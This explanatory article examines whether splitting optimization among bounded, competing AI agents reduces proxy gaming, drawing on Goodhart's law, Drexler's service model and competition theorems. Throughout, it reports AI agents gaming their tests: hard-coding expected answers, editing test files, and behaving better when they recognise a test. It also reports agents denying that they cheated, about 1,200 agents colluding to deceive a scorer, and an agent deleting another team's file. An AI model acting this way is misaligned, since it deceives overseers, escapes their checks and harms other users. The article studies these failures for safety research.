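# Does dividing optimization among many competing, bounded agents reduce proxy gaming?

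## What proxy gaming is and how optimization can be divided

Proxy gaming means raising a measure of success in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. The goal is called the target, and the measure used to reward or choose agents is called the proxy. For example, a hospital's target is healthy patients, but if it cannot observe skill directly, it may rank surgeons by the share of their patients who survive. A surgeon can raise that share by operating better, but also by turning away the sickest patients, which makes nobody healthier.

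Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained AI model games its proxy. Developers often train and test coding models with unit tests, small automatic checks that a program returns the right output, so passing the tests stands in for correct code. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents a folder containing a hard programming problem and most of its tests. Some agents wrote the expected answers straight into the program, and Google's agent once altered the test file.

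In a larger case from 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful repairs (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). Each retrieved fix raised the model's score without improving its ability to repair software that nobody had repaired yet, which the score is meant to measure.

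Proxy gaming can happen without intent. Rogero also describes a model that learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more cases. The model did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

How much gaming occurs depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how hard someone searches or selects for a high proxy score. A developer that runs millions of training episodes applies far more of it than a hospital that compares three surgeons. One proposal for reducing gaming is to divide the work among many limited, competing agents instead of giving it to a unified optimizer, which is a single agent that pursues one objective across a whole task.

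### Reward hacking at the end of 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes 25 scenarios in which an agent can finish an ordinary task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), but not wide enough to account for the difference between the lowest and highest rates.

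The low scores deserve some suspicion because a measured cheating rate is itself a proxy. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test environment stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the result as tentative, and it came from a couple of days' work on a single environment, but it suggests that a good score can partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. Cheating was more obvious earlier in the year, when the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

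It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, though each found an exception in one developer's models, and a third that found they cheat less. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2025 reasoning models cheated less as they improved, but they used a fixed set of problems and could not rule out that the improved models cheat on harder problems instead.

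### Goodhart's law and the best of a hundred

The general principle is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern spread in 1997, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Strathern's "target" is the measure that people have begun to chase, which is the proxy in the terms used here.)

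*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, the proxy and target correlate imperfectly, so a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players but misses better ones. In the extremal kind, the relation between the two changes at extreme values. In the causal kind, someone raises the proxy without affecting the target. In the adversarial kind, other agents learn what the proxy is and exploit it.

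The regressional kind is easy to calculate. Suppose a buyer can see only a noisy score of each candidate's work. Quality and measurement error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the proxy is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest proxy score among 100 candidates averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, or about 1.77.

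The winner's score is therefore double its real quality. The buyer has still done well, since a random candidate's quality averages 0 and a perfect judge of quality would have got only 2.51. Generating K candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score is called best-of-K. The winner's average quality keeps rising with K, from 1.09 at K = 10 to 2.72 at K = 10,000.

Quality keeps rising because extreme values of a normal variable are rare. A score of 3.55 could consist entirely of error, but a moderately good candidate with a moderately lucky measurement is about 23 times as likely. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the general formula. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and the covariance between them is c, then under hard selection quality makes up a share (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) of the proxy score. With a and b at 1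 and c at 0, the share is one half. They call this case benign because quality keeps rising even as the proxy becomes less informative about which of the top candidates is better.

The formula also shows that the benign case can fail if error varies more than quality and tends to fall as quality rises. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so the buyer gets a quarter of a point less quality for each extra point of proxy score. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that quality varies more than error.

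Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can also fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding some size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows, so enormous errors occasionally occur. As a crude example, suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is accurate except that one candidate in a thousand hits a bug in the grader and gains between 100 and 1,000 points. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates will almost always be one that missed the bug, with quality around 0.9. With 10,000 candidates, the highest-scoring will almost certainly be the one that gained the most from the bug, and its quality will average about 0.5, no better than a candidate picked at random.

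Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when error is independent of quality, the effect of harder selection depends on the tails of both. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no ceiling, harder selection raises expected quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, expected quality eventually returns to that of an unselected candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that expected quality rises and then falls under a power-law error, a standard heavy-tailed kind, even when the error is tiny compared with the spread of quality. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that a buyer should not select more harshly than the top 49% if proxy and quality correlate at 0.9, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires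 a correlation of 0.99995. They also showed that expected quality can fall without limit when the error depends on quality.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score text roughly as human raters would, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary chat. Cheating on code is more like the grader bug, since an agent that rewrites the tests can get full marks whatever its program does. The error also isn't independent of quality in code. Gabor and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex agent cheated more often when honest work could not pass. It wrote in the expected answers on 0.7% of 145 sound problems, but on four of the nine whose tests were faulty or rejected valid solutions.

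### Bounding, dividing and competing

The proposal to divide optimization among many competing, bounded agents combines three changes that a designer can make separately.

Bounding an agent means limiting its task, time, resources or search. A bound can reduce gaming even with a single agent. In the grader example, an agent that may try 10 candidates delivers quality of 0.9, while one that may try 10,000 delivers 0.5. In the bell-curve example, the same bound only lowers quality. A limit on search is therefore worthwhile only if the errors are bad enough. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point past which more optimization does harm. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. Their conclusion is about single systems and doesn't depend on competition.

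Designers can also limit what an agent may do without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a policy that sets when an agent must pause for the user's approval. In simulated office work, the policy cut the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because better training had already made such outcomes rare. These outcomes include more than proxy gaming, but the comparison isolates the effect of bounding one agent.

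Dividing the work means giving each agent a different part of it. The parts may be easier to measure than the whole, which would help reduce proxy gaming. Using many agents does not help by itself. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board and looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

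Competition adds selection among agents, which weakens the case for dividing optimization. If 100 firms each submit one candidate and the buyer takes the highest score, the result is best-of-100 again, with the same 1.77 of error. If each firm first tries 100 candidates against the same score, the buyer gets the best of 10,000. Each firm has stayed within a modest limit, but together they have searched as hard as one large optimizer. So if competition reduces proxy gaming, it must do so in another way, such as by giving buyers alternatives or giving rivals a reason to expose each other's faults.

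### Four arrangements

People who say that optimization should be spread out have at least four different arrangements in mind.

Many judges can score one optimizer, which multiplies the measurements without dividing the agent. In their fuller checks, Gabor and colleagues had five AI judges read each agent's program, ran separate checks for edited test files and failures on hidden tests, and had a person review anything that a judge or check flagged. Majka and El-Mhamdi likewise suggest combining several proxies, in the hope that their errors partly cancel.

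Specialised services divide the task instead. One system might write a program, another write its tests and a third check it for security holes. Each would have a narrow job and no control over the others. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, has proposed that advanced AI in general could take this form.

Rival providers each offer to do the whole task, and the user picks one of them. For example, a company choosing a coding agent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google might well consult Gray Swan's table. Once enough customers use the table, developers have a commercial reason to lower their models' cheating rates, but also a reason to lower only the rates it measures.

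Finally, in a market, many traders form a price that others use as a measure. A contract might pay $1 if a drug passes its trial, so a price of 60 cents serves as a forecast of a 60% chance of success. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, but someone who wants the drug to look promising can spend money to push the price up.

Supporters of division expect narrow tasks and separate checks to leave less room for gaming. Supporters of competition add that even biased agents can serve users well, as long as their biases differ and they must compete for users to choose them. Critics reply that competition rewards whoever games the proxy best and punishes those who hold back. The two sides disagree about whether judges make different mistakes, whether buyers can see the quality of what they buy, and whether competitors will collude. They also disagree about whether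 groups of agents behave better than single agents, and how well market prices resist manipulation by someone willing to lose money.

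## The case for dividing work among bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing one kind of task, such as translating text or designing a circuit. He called the full set "comprehensive AI services" because together they would cover everything a general agent could do, including developing new services. Much writing on AI risk in the 2010s had assumed instead that advanced AI would arrive as one general agent, which would improve itself and then pursue some goal across the world.

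Drexler was mainly worried about catastrophe, but his argument also applies to proxy gaming, because many of the limits that would stop a service from seizing resources also remove ways to raise a score dishonestly.

### Bounded tasks and stable products

People buy AI to do particular jobs by a deadline and within a budget, so Drexler expected services to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things along the way, including self-preservation and more resources. Drexler replied that this holds only for goals that reach indefinitely into the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. The same would be true of a far more intelligent version, which would waste any effort it put into acquiring extra computers.

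Drexler also separated developing a service from running it. A development process collects data from many copies in use, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. The released version stays fixed until developers replace it, so customers use the same system that developers tested. Development is itself a set of services with bounded tasks, such as producing a better translator on a given set of machines within a week.

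In this picture, no component has an open-ended goal over the world, and combining the components need not produce an agent that has one. A client can ask one service for a plan and a rival service to criticize it, whereas a single agent would be evaluating its own plan. Drexler thought that AI development already worked roughly like this and recommended that developers continue this way. He also granted that there is no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people could use the services to build such agents.

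### A market inside the computer

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running large computer systems as markets. Each program, or part of a program, would own resources such as processor time and storage, buy what it needed from others and charge for its services. No program could read or alter another's contents, a rule called encapsulation, which Miller and Drexler likened to property rights. Prices would carry information that no central planner could gather. To decide whether a long calculation was worthwhile, a program would only need to compare the price its result would sell for with the cost of the processor time.

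In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler asked what kinds of program would come to dominate under different measures of success. One example was EURISKO, an AI program by Douglas Lenat that evolved its own rules of thumb and favoured those that scored well on "interestingness". Miller and Drexler judged that the rules best able to survive there were "self-rewarding", which is a form of proxy gaming. In a computer market, the measure of success is net worth. Programs can't steal or print money, so they must get others to pay them, and Miller and Drexler expected the survivors to be "productive and wary".

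Payment is a proxy too, but it comes from a buyer who loses money by paying for rubbish. How much protection that gives depends on what buyers do when a supplier cheats them. Miller and Drexler illustrated this with a simulation of repeated dealing, based on a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In each round, two honest traders get 3 points each and two cheats get 1 each, while a cheat who meets an honest trader gets 5 and the honest trader gets 0. Over 200 rounds, a trader that always cheats makes 1,000 points from a "sucker" that never retaliates, but only 204 from a trader that starts honestly and then copies its opponent's previous move. Two of these copiers trading with each other make 600 each. In the simulation, cheats spread while suckers were common, drove their numbers down and then died out. If that is a fair guide, a market discourages cheating only when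 enough buyers notice it and retaliate. Miller and Drexler offered many of their points as hypotheses to test.

### How the limits should reduce gaming

A short horizon removes an agent's chance to influence later events. Suppose a company rewards an agent for a drug's sales over ten years. The agent could raise its score by finding a better drug, but also by influencing the trial, the regulator's opinion or the advertising. A service that proposes molecules and then stops can affect sales only through the molecules it proposes.

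Drexler made a related point about advice. Suppose honest advice is worth 10 to a client who follows it, and half of clients do, while slanted advice is worth 8 and 90% of clients follow it. If developers score an adviser on total results, honest advice scores 5 and slanted advice scores 7.2. If they score only how the advice works out for clients who follow it, honest advice scores 10 and slanted advice scores 8, so the adviser no longer gains by manipulating the client. But Drexler conceded that if developers compete for demand, the most appealing advice will often win even when it is harmful.

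The short horizon also leaves out harm that appears years after delivery. Such harm affects the score only if someone adds a prediction of it, and that prediction is another proxy.

Limiting the actions a service can take prevents gaming that depends on actions outside its task. Google's coding agent could alter a test file, as Gabor and colleagues found, because it had permission to write to the folder. A service that could only submit a program could not have done this. It could still write the expected answers into the program if it could see the tests, so the designer has to limit information as well as actions. Drexler noted that limits on information hold even when nobody understands how a component works inside, because the component can't use or pass on information it doesn't have.

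Drexler expected pressure for efficiency to limit services further. If developers penalize a service for the computing power it uses, optimization removes abilities that the task doesn't need. This argument is persuasive for abilities unrelated to the task, but much less so for gaming. Writing in the expected answers usually takes less computing power than solving the problem, so the penalty would favour gaming. Drexler would also penalize unintended effects that matter to people, but someone would have to measure those effects, and a service could game that measure too.

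Checks at each handover expose intermediate results that could stay hidden inside a unified optimizer. Drexler listed standard engineering practices that depend on separate parties, including competing proposals, independent review and teams that try to break a design. He also argued that sufficiently diverse systems would rarely manage to collude. Checks help most when a part is easier to judge than the whole. For example, it is easier to test whether a molecule binds to an enzyme than whether a research programme will make patients healthier.

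The checks are more effective when the buyer can replace suppliers. A buyer who catches one supplier gaming can switch to another, and a buyer with two suppliers can compare their work. But if the buyer can't detect gaming, switching to whichever supplier scores highest is another round of best-of-K selection.

Separating development from deployment has a similar weakness. A fixed service can't learn new ways to game its proxy while it is in use, and testers have time to find the ones it has already learned. But this only moves the optimization into development, where training may reward millions of attempts against the same proxy. If a service learns to cheat in training, every copy will keep cheating after release.

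### Designing a drug through a chain of services

Drexler used biomedical research as a test case to answer an example by the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. Drexler thought it implausible that developers would treat all of cancer research as a single task. Scientists develop techniques, model biological systems and run experiments, while other people allocate money, treat patients and regulate the work. Different AI systems could take over many of these jobs, and the law would still require humans to oversee several of them.

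Suppose a company wants a drug for a kidney disease whose patients have high levels of a certain protein in their blood. One service finds an enzyme that the body needs to make the protein. A design service proposes molecules to block the enzyme, using a program that predicts how tightly each will bind. A laboratory service makes the most promising molecules and measures their binding. Other services test for toxicity, run the clinical trial and analyse the results, and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug.

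The laboratory would catch the simplest kind of gaming. If the design service searches a million molecules, some will score near the top because of errors in the prediction program. Most of these will fail when the laboratory measures real binding, and the company will waste some tests. A unified agent that designed the molecules, chose the tests and wrote the report could pick whichever test made its designs look good.

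Other errors would get past the laboratory. Suppose its instrument detects binding by a glow, but some molecules glow without binding. A second laboratory with a different method would probably reject them, but one with the same instrument would repeat the mistake. If a bad molecule has a 10% chance of passing each of three checks, it passes all three once in 1,000 times when the checks fail independently, but once in 10 when they all share the same flaw.

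The company could also make the problem worse by trying to improve the design service. If it retrains the service on the laboratory's results, training will reward any molecule that passes the laboratory's test, including those that glow, and the test will become the new proxy instead of a check on the old one. This could easily happen under Drexler's plan, since developers would upgrade services using experience from their use. The company can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training, but the service would then learn more slowly.

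No handover would catch a mistake in the original choice of protein. If high levels of the protein are a symptom of the disease and not a cause, the molecule can block the enzyme, the toxicity tests can be sound, and the trial can correctly show that protein levels fall. Every service has then met its specification, yet the patients are no healthier. A trial that counted kidney failures would reveal the problem, but it might take years, and each service has a short horizon. The chain protects patients only if at least one stage measures their health, or something very close to it, and has the authority to stop the drug.

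Drexler acknowledged that a system of services could go wrong in ways that the individual services did not. He warned that interacting services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that systems which give people what they think they want can still do harm, as when news spreads regardless of whether it is true. His remedies include further study, monitoring after release and AI models that predict what people would disapprove of. Monitoring would help with the kidney drug if someone tracked patients' health. A model that predicts disapproval probably wouldn't help, because it would have learned from people who also believed that lowering the protein was good.

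### Would the services stay separate?

The safety case matters little if unified agents do the work better. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler, expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. But in *Comments on CAIS*, he argued that in the longer run, powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

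Ngo's main reason was that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the critique, for example, Ngo had to remember and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and it is hard to see how separate services would share that work. Systems that learn their own internal divisions of labour may also outperform systems whose divisions people can understand. And if many services need the same abilities, merging the services saves effort.

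Drexler argued that human organisations already achieve what no individual can by dividing knowledge among specialists, and that a chemist gains little from also handling customer relations. He also pointed out that some AI translation systems had learned to divide their work among specialised parts without being told to. This is evidence for specialisation, but it doesn't show that the parts will have boundaries an outsider can inspect, which the checks against gaming require.

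Some person or system must also coordinate the services. Ngo argued that an overseer service able to combine them for any task would need broad knowledge and long plans, so it would be hard to keep bounded. In the drug example, an overseer rewarded for approvals could choose the more lenient laboratory or the trial design more likely to favor the drug. Each supplier would still have a narrow job, but a single optimizer would control the checks. Ngo guessed that Drexler would also build the overseer from bounded services. If so, they disagree about how well such an overseer could compete.

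Humans could coordinate the services, but Ngo expected pressure to remove them. A company whose chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy has little reason to keep the executive, and it might then give the whole system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Drexler thought the pressure would be weaker for strategy than for fast decisions such as trading, since an AI that can make excellent decisions can offer people excellent options and let them choose.

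Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* treated the dispute as a question in economics. In Hanson's view, everyone involved agreed that outsiders can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than the services' insides, but they disagreed about how large the most efficient services would be. Economists ask the same question about firms when they study whether a company should make a component or buy it. Firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main decisions, or what is hard to specify in a contract. Without such reasons, smaller units tend to be more efficient, and Hanson noted that predictions that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies had proved badly exaggerated.

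Miller and Drexler drew on this theory in 1988. Following the economist Ronald Coase, they explained that firms exist because negotiation, accounting and establishing trust all cost money, and they predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade" inside computers too. This is a problem for the safety case, because checking work at each handover adds to these costs. If each of ten handovers adds 3% to the cost of a product, the total rises by about 34%, and a competitor that merges the stages can undercut it. Checks also take time. Hanson quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who guessed that human checking of subtasks might delay a cancer cure by hours or by months. Hanson advised removing policies that favour large technology firms, such as taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

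Developments since 2019 support both sides. In a 2023 discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a commenter observed that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's writing had implied. Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes AI as "a resource, not a thing" and points out that systems with many components have become dominant, and that much of the work now lies in coordinating them. Both observations are correct, since developers often divide a workflow into roles and then use the same general model for several of them. People can place checks at the handovers between roles, but a model that reviews the work of another copy of itself is likely to miss some of the same errors. A general model also brings broad knowledge of how people test AI to each narrow job, which Drexler's specialised services would have lacked.

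Drexler's newer work doesn't settle how far the merging will go. According to a summary of the sympathetic essay *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, the questions he leaves underexplored include when people might still want agents and how economic concentration will develop.

### Markets designed for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) credit Drexler's model as a precedent but draw a less reassuring conclusion from it. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. For example, one agent might assign the work for a financial report, another find company filings, a third extract the revenue figures and a fourth analyse the trend. With enough combinations like this, the network could perform any task that people routinely do. It might also do harm that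 tests of the individual agents would not predict, and people might not notice when it became generally capable.

So Tomašev and colleagues want to supplement division with a deliberately designed market for agents to trade in, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. They suggest this could be easier than controlling a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more readily than reasoning inside an agent. Like the checks in the drug chain, the four layers protect well only if they tend not to fail together.

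Several of the market rules proposed by Tomašev and colleagues would affect gaming directly. An agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and receive only the access that role requires. Before taking on a high-stakes job, the agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. An automatic contract would release payment only after confirming that the work met its terms, with an AI judge assessing anything too complex for a simple rule. These rules make gaming more expensive when the overseer or judge detects it. They also give agents a new proxy to game, the judge's verdict, and Tomašev and colleagues note that judges will need protection against manipulation.

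Tomašev and colleagues also apply Goodhart's law to their own monitoring. If a market halts agents that trade too quickly, for instance, advanced agents will learn to trade just below the limit. They recommend changing the measures and keeping them hidden, as financial auditors do. Secrecy makes it harder for agents to aim at a threshold, but an agent that can tell when it is being audited could still behave well only during audits.

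Competition may also cause careful agents to lose business to careless ones, because safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but they admit that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which develops its own scheme for governing economies of AI agents, notes that its rules against monopoly do not specifically address the disadvantage that safety checks create.

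Someone would also have to build and run these markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies that people design from those that emerge as agents spread and join the existing human economy, and it treats the second kind as the default. A designed market needs a central body to issue identities, hold bonds and halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture that body and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They call for several independent overseers and ways to keep them accountable, but they don't settle how to do that while keeping the central enforcement that the market needs.

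## The case that competition between biased agents serves the user

The markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose need a central body, which someone could capture. Competition might protect users without such a body. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first released in September 2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues proved that a user with access to several AI models can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned one, even if none of the models is aligned with her. The proof requires the models' biases to differ in the right way, but the models don't have to be narrow or short-sighted like Drexler's services.

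The main example is a doctor who takes advice from models sponsored by drug makers. A model that pushes its sponsor's drug creates a problem similar to proxy gaming, though it isn't cheating on a test. The sponsor cares partly about sales, while the target is the patient's health.

### Advisers with interests of their own

In the basic game, a user must choose an action without knowing the state of the world, such as which disease a patient has. Several AI providers have information about the state. The user and the providers have preferences about which action she takes in each state, and a provider cares about her action even if she ignores its model.

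Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply at any point in a conversation, given the information it has. This corresponds to releasing a fixed version of a model. The user learns these rules, for example by trying the models, and decides how to question the models and act on their answers. When a case arises, she talks to each model separately for a set number of rounds and then acts. Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game, meaning sets of conversation rules in which no provider can gain by changing only its own rule.

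Economists have studied simpler versions. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described "Bayesian persuasion", in which an informed sender commits to a way of reporting what it knows and a receiver acts on the report. Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui found in 2020 that rival senders with exactly opposed interests reveal everything, but only under a technical condition that typically requires a different best action for every state. Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues found in 2022 that competition can force full disclosure when the receiver picks one sender and each sender has some chance of sharing the receiver's interests exactly. Collina and colleagues need neither condition and allow long conversations in which both sides have information.

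### The convex hull condition

What they assume instead is that the user's interests are close to a weighted average of the providers' interests. The set of all weighted averages of some functions is called their convex hull. In symbols, for every action a and state y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is the user's utility, which rates how good action a is for her in state y from 0 to 1. Uᵢ(a, y) is the utility of provider i, one of k providers. The weights w₁ to wₖ can't be negative and sum to 1. The constant c allows for providers whose utility is higher or lower than the user's by the same amount in every case, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. The alignment error ε is the largest gap that remains. Nobody has to calculate the weights, since the theorem only requires that suitable ones exist. Adding a provider can't increase the smallest possible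 ε, because its weight can be zero.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B, and she can't tell which. Her utility is 0.7 when she prescribes the right drug and 0.3 when she prescribes the wrong one. Each maker's utility equals hers, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its own drug or minus 0.3 if she prescribes its rival's.

| Outcome | Doctor | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|---|
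| Patient needs A, gets A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Patient needs B, gets A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Patient needs B, gets B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Patient needs A, gets B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The two makers' opposite biases cancel, so the average of their utilities equals the doctor's in every row, and the condition holds with c and ε both zero.

If maker A has the only model, it does best by having the model recommend drug A for everyone. The doctor has no other information and does no better by ignoring the advice, so her utility averages 0.5, while maker A averages 0.8 and maker B 0.2. Maker B can do better by releasing a model that gives truthful advice. The doctor switches to it, and she and both makers then average 0.7. Maker A can't win her back with worse advice. Once both models give truthful advice, neither maker can gain by changing its model.

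The general proof works the same way. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that the aligned model would use, and she would act on it. Her gain would equal a weighted average of the providers' gains, give or take 2ε. So if she would gain more than 2ε, at least one provider would also gain by revealing useful information that had been withheld, and would have switched already.

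### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result. In the first, the user talks to all the models before acting. Her expected utility in every equilibrium is then at most 2ε below what she would get from a single perfectly aligned model. The proof requires that she act the same way whichever provider switches to honest advice. This condition holds if she could learn the best action from an aligned model, for instance because messages are long enough to convey all the model's information.

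The second version allows for a user who isn't perfectly rational. She reports her honest estimates in every round and then chooses with some randomness, favouring actions that look better. She picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λv), where v is its estimated utility and λ measures how consistently she picks the best. With λ = 10, an action that looks 0.1 better is about 2.7 times as likely. An aligned model now only has to teach her roughly how good each action is. To ensure this, Collina and colleagues assume that her information overlaps with the models', so that hers adds less once she has theirs. She loses at most 2ε, plus ln(n)/λ for her random choices among n actions, plus an estimation error that shrinks as conversations get longer.

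That last term makes the second guarantee very weak in practice. Even with two actions and ε = 0, the formula guarantees a total loss below 0.3 only with more than 10²² rounds of conversation. The formula covers the worst case, and real conversations may converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

In the third version, the user tries all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. She again gets within 2ε of what she would get from an aligned model, and this version needs no assumption about how much she could learn from an aligned model. Because she uses a single model, the outcome depends on its conversation rule and not on who provides it.

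Competition between biased advisers helps the user only if the advisers respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example involving a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone without advice. The defence describes half of the guilty as innocent, which is just few enough for the judge to acquit everyone the defence calls innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone. A prosecutor who anticipated the defence would reveal the truth, which would double the prosecutor's payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 and give the judge the full 2.

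### Biases that providers share

Averaging can't remove a bias that every provider has. Suppose the doctor must now decide whether to treat patients at all. Half the patients need treatment, and the hospital splits its orders equally between the two makers. Her utility is still 0.7 for a right decision and 0.3 for a wrong one. Each maker's utility is hers plus 0.3 when she treats a patient and hers minus 0.3 when she doesn't.

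If both models recommend treatment for everyone, each maker averages 0.8. A maker that switched to honest advice would get 0.7, so neither switches, and the doctor stays at 0.5. The makers have the same bias, so any weighted average of them has it too, and the constant c doesn't help because it shifts treating and not treating by the same amount. So ε is 0.3, and the theorem guarantees the doctor only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is less than she would get by tossing a coin.

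A small shared bias may do no harm. If the bias is 0.1 instead of 0.3, a maker gets 0.6 when the doctor correctly leaves a patient untreated and 0.4 when she treats that patient needlessly, so both makers prefer to be honest. Competition fails here only when the shared bias outweighs the makers' concern for patients.

Models can also share a bias because a competitor is missing. The doctor example works because the maker of every relevant drug has a model in the market. But if the best treatment is a generic drug or more exercise, and nobody sponsors a model that favours it, all the models may be biased against it.

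Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to build aligned models but make random errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, a simple average of enough models comes close to the user's utility. With 10 actions and 100 states, their formula requires 530 models for 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is conservative, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

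### Experiments with models and simulated markets

Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic by looking for weighted averages of AI judgments that match a given set of preferences. In one experiment, the language model GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and these scores stood in for the user's utility. The model then scored the scenarios again under 100 rewordings of the instruction, which stood in for 100 imperfectly aligned AIs. A second experiment used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with the average human rating as the user's utility and 100 prompt variants as the AIs.

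With all 100 variants available, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single variant's on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. The typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, fell by less, about 31% on ETHICS and 46% on MovieLens. The theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states, which could remain high while the average falls.

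Variants of one prompt are a poor substitute for rival companies because they all run on the same model and share its errors. On ETHICS, the same model also stands in for the human, so a moral blind spot in GPT-4.1-mini would appear on both sides and not count as an error. MovieLens avoids this problem by using real ratings. The simple average of the variants did worse there than the best single variant, so their errors did not cancel on their own, and the weights had to be fitted to human ratings. Rewordings also deviate from the original instruction roughly at random, whereas a company's commercial interests push consistently in one direction.

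A third experiment, closer to the real situation, compared different language models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, sampling 50 respondents from each of four survey panels. The best non-negative combination of models consistently matched people better than the best single model did. But the opinions a model expresses in a survey may differ considerably from its provider's commercial interests.

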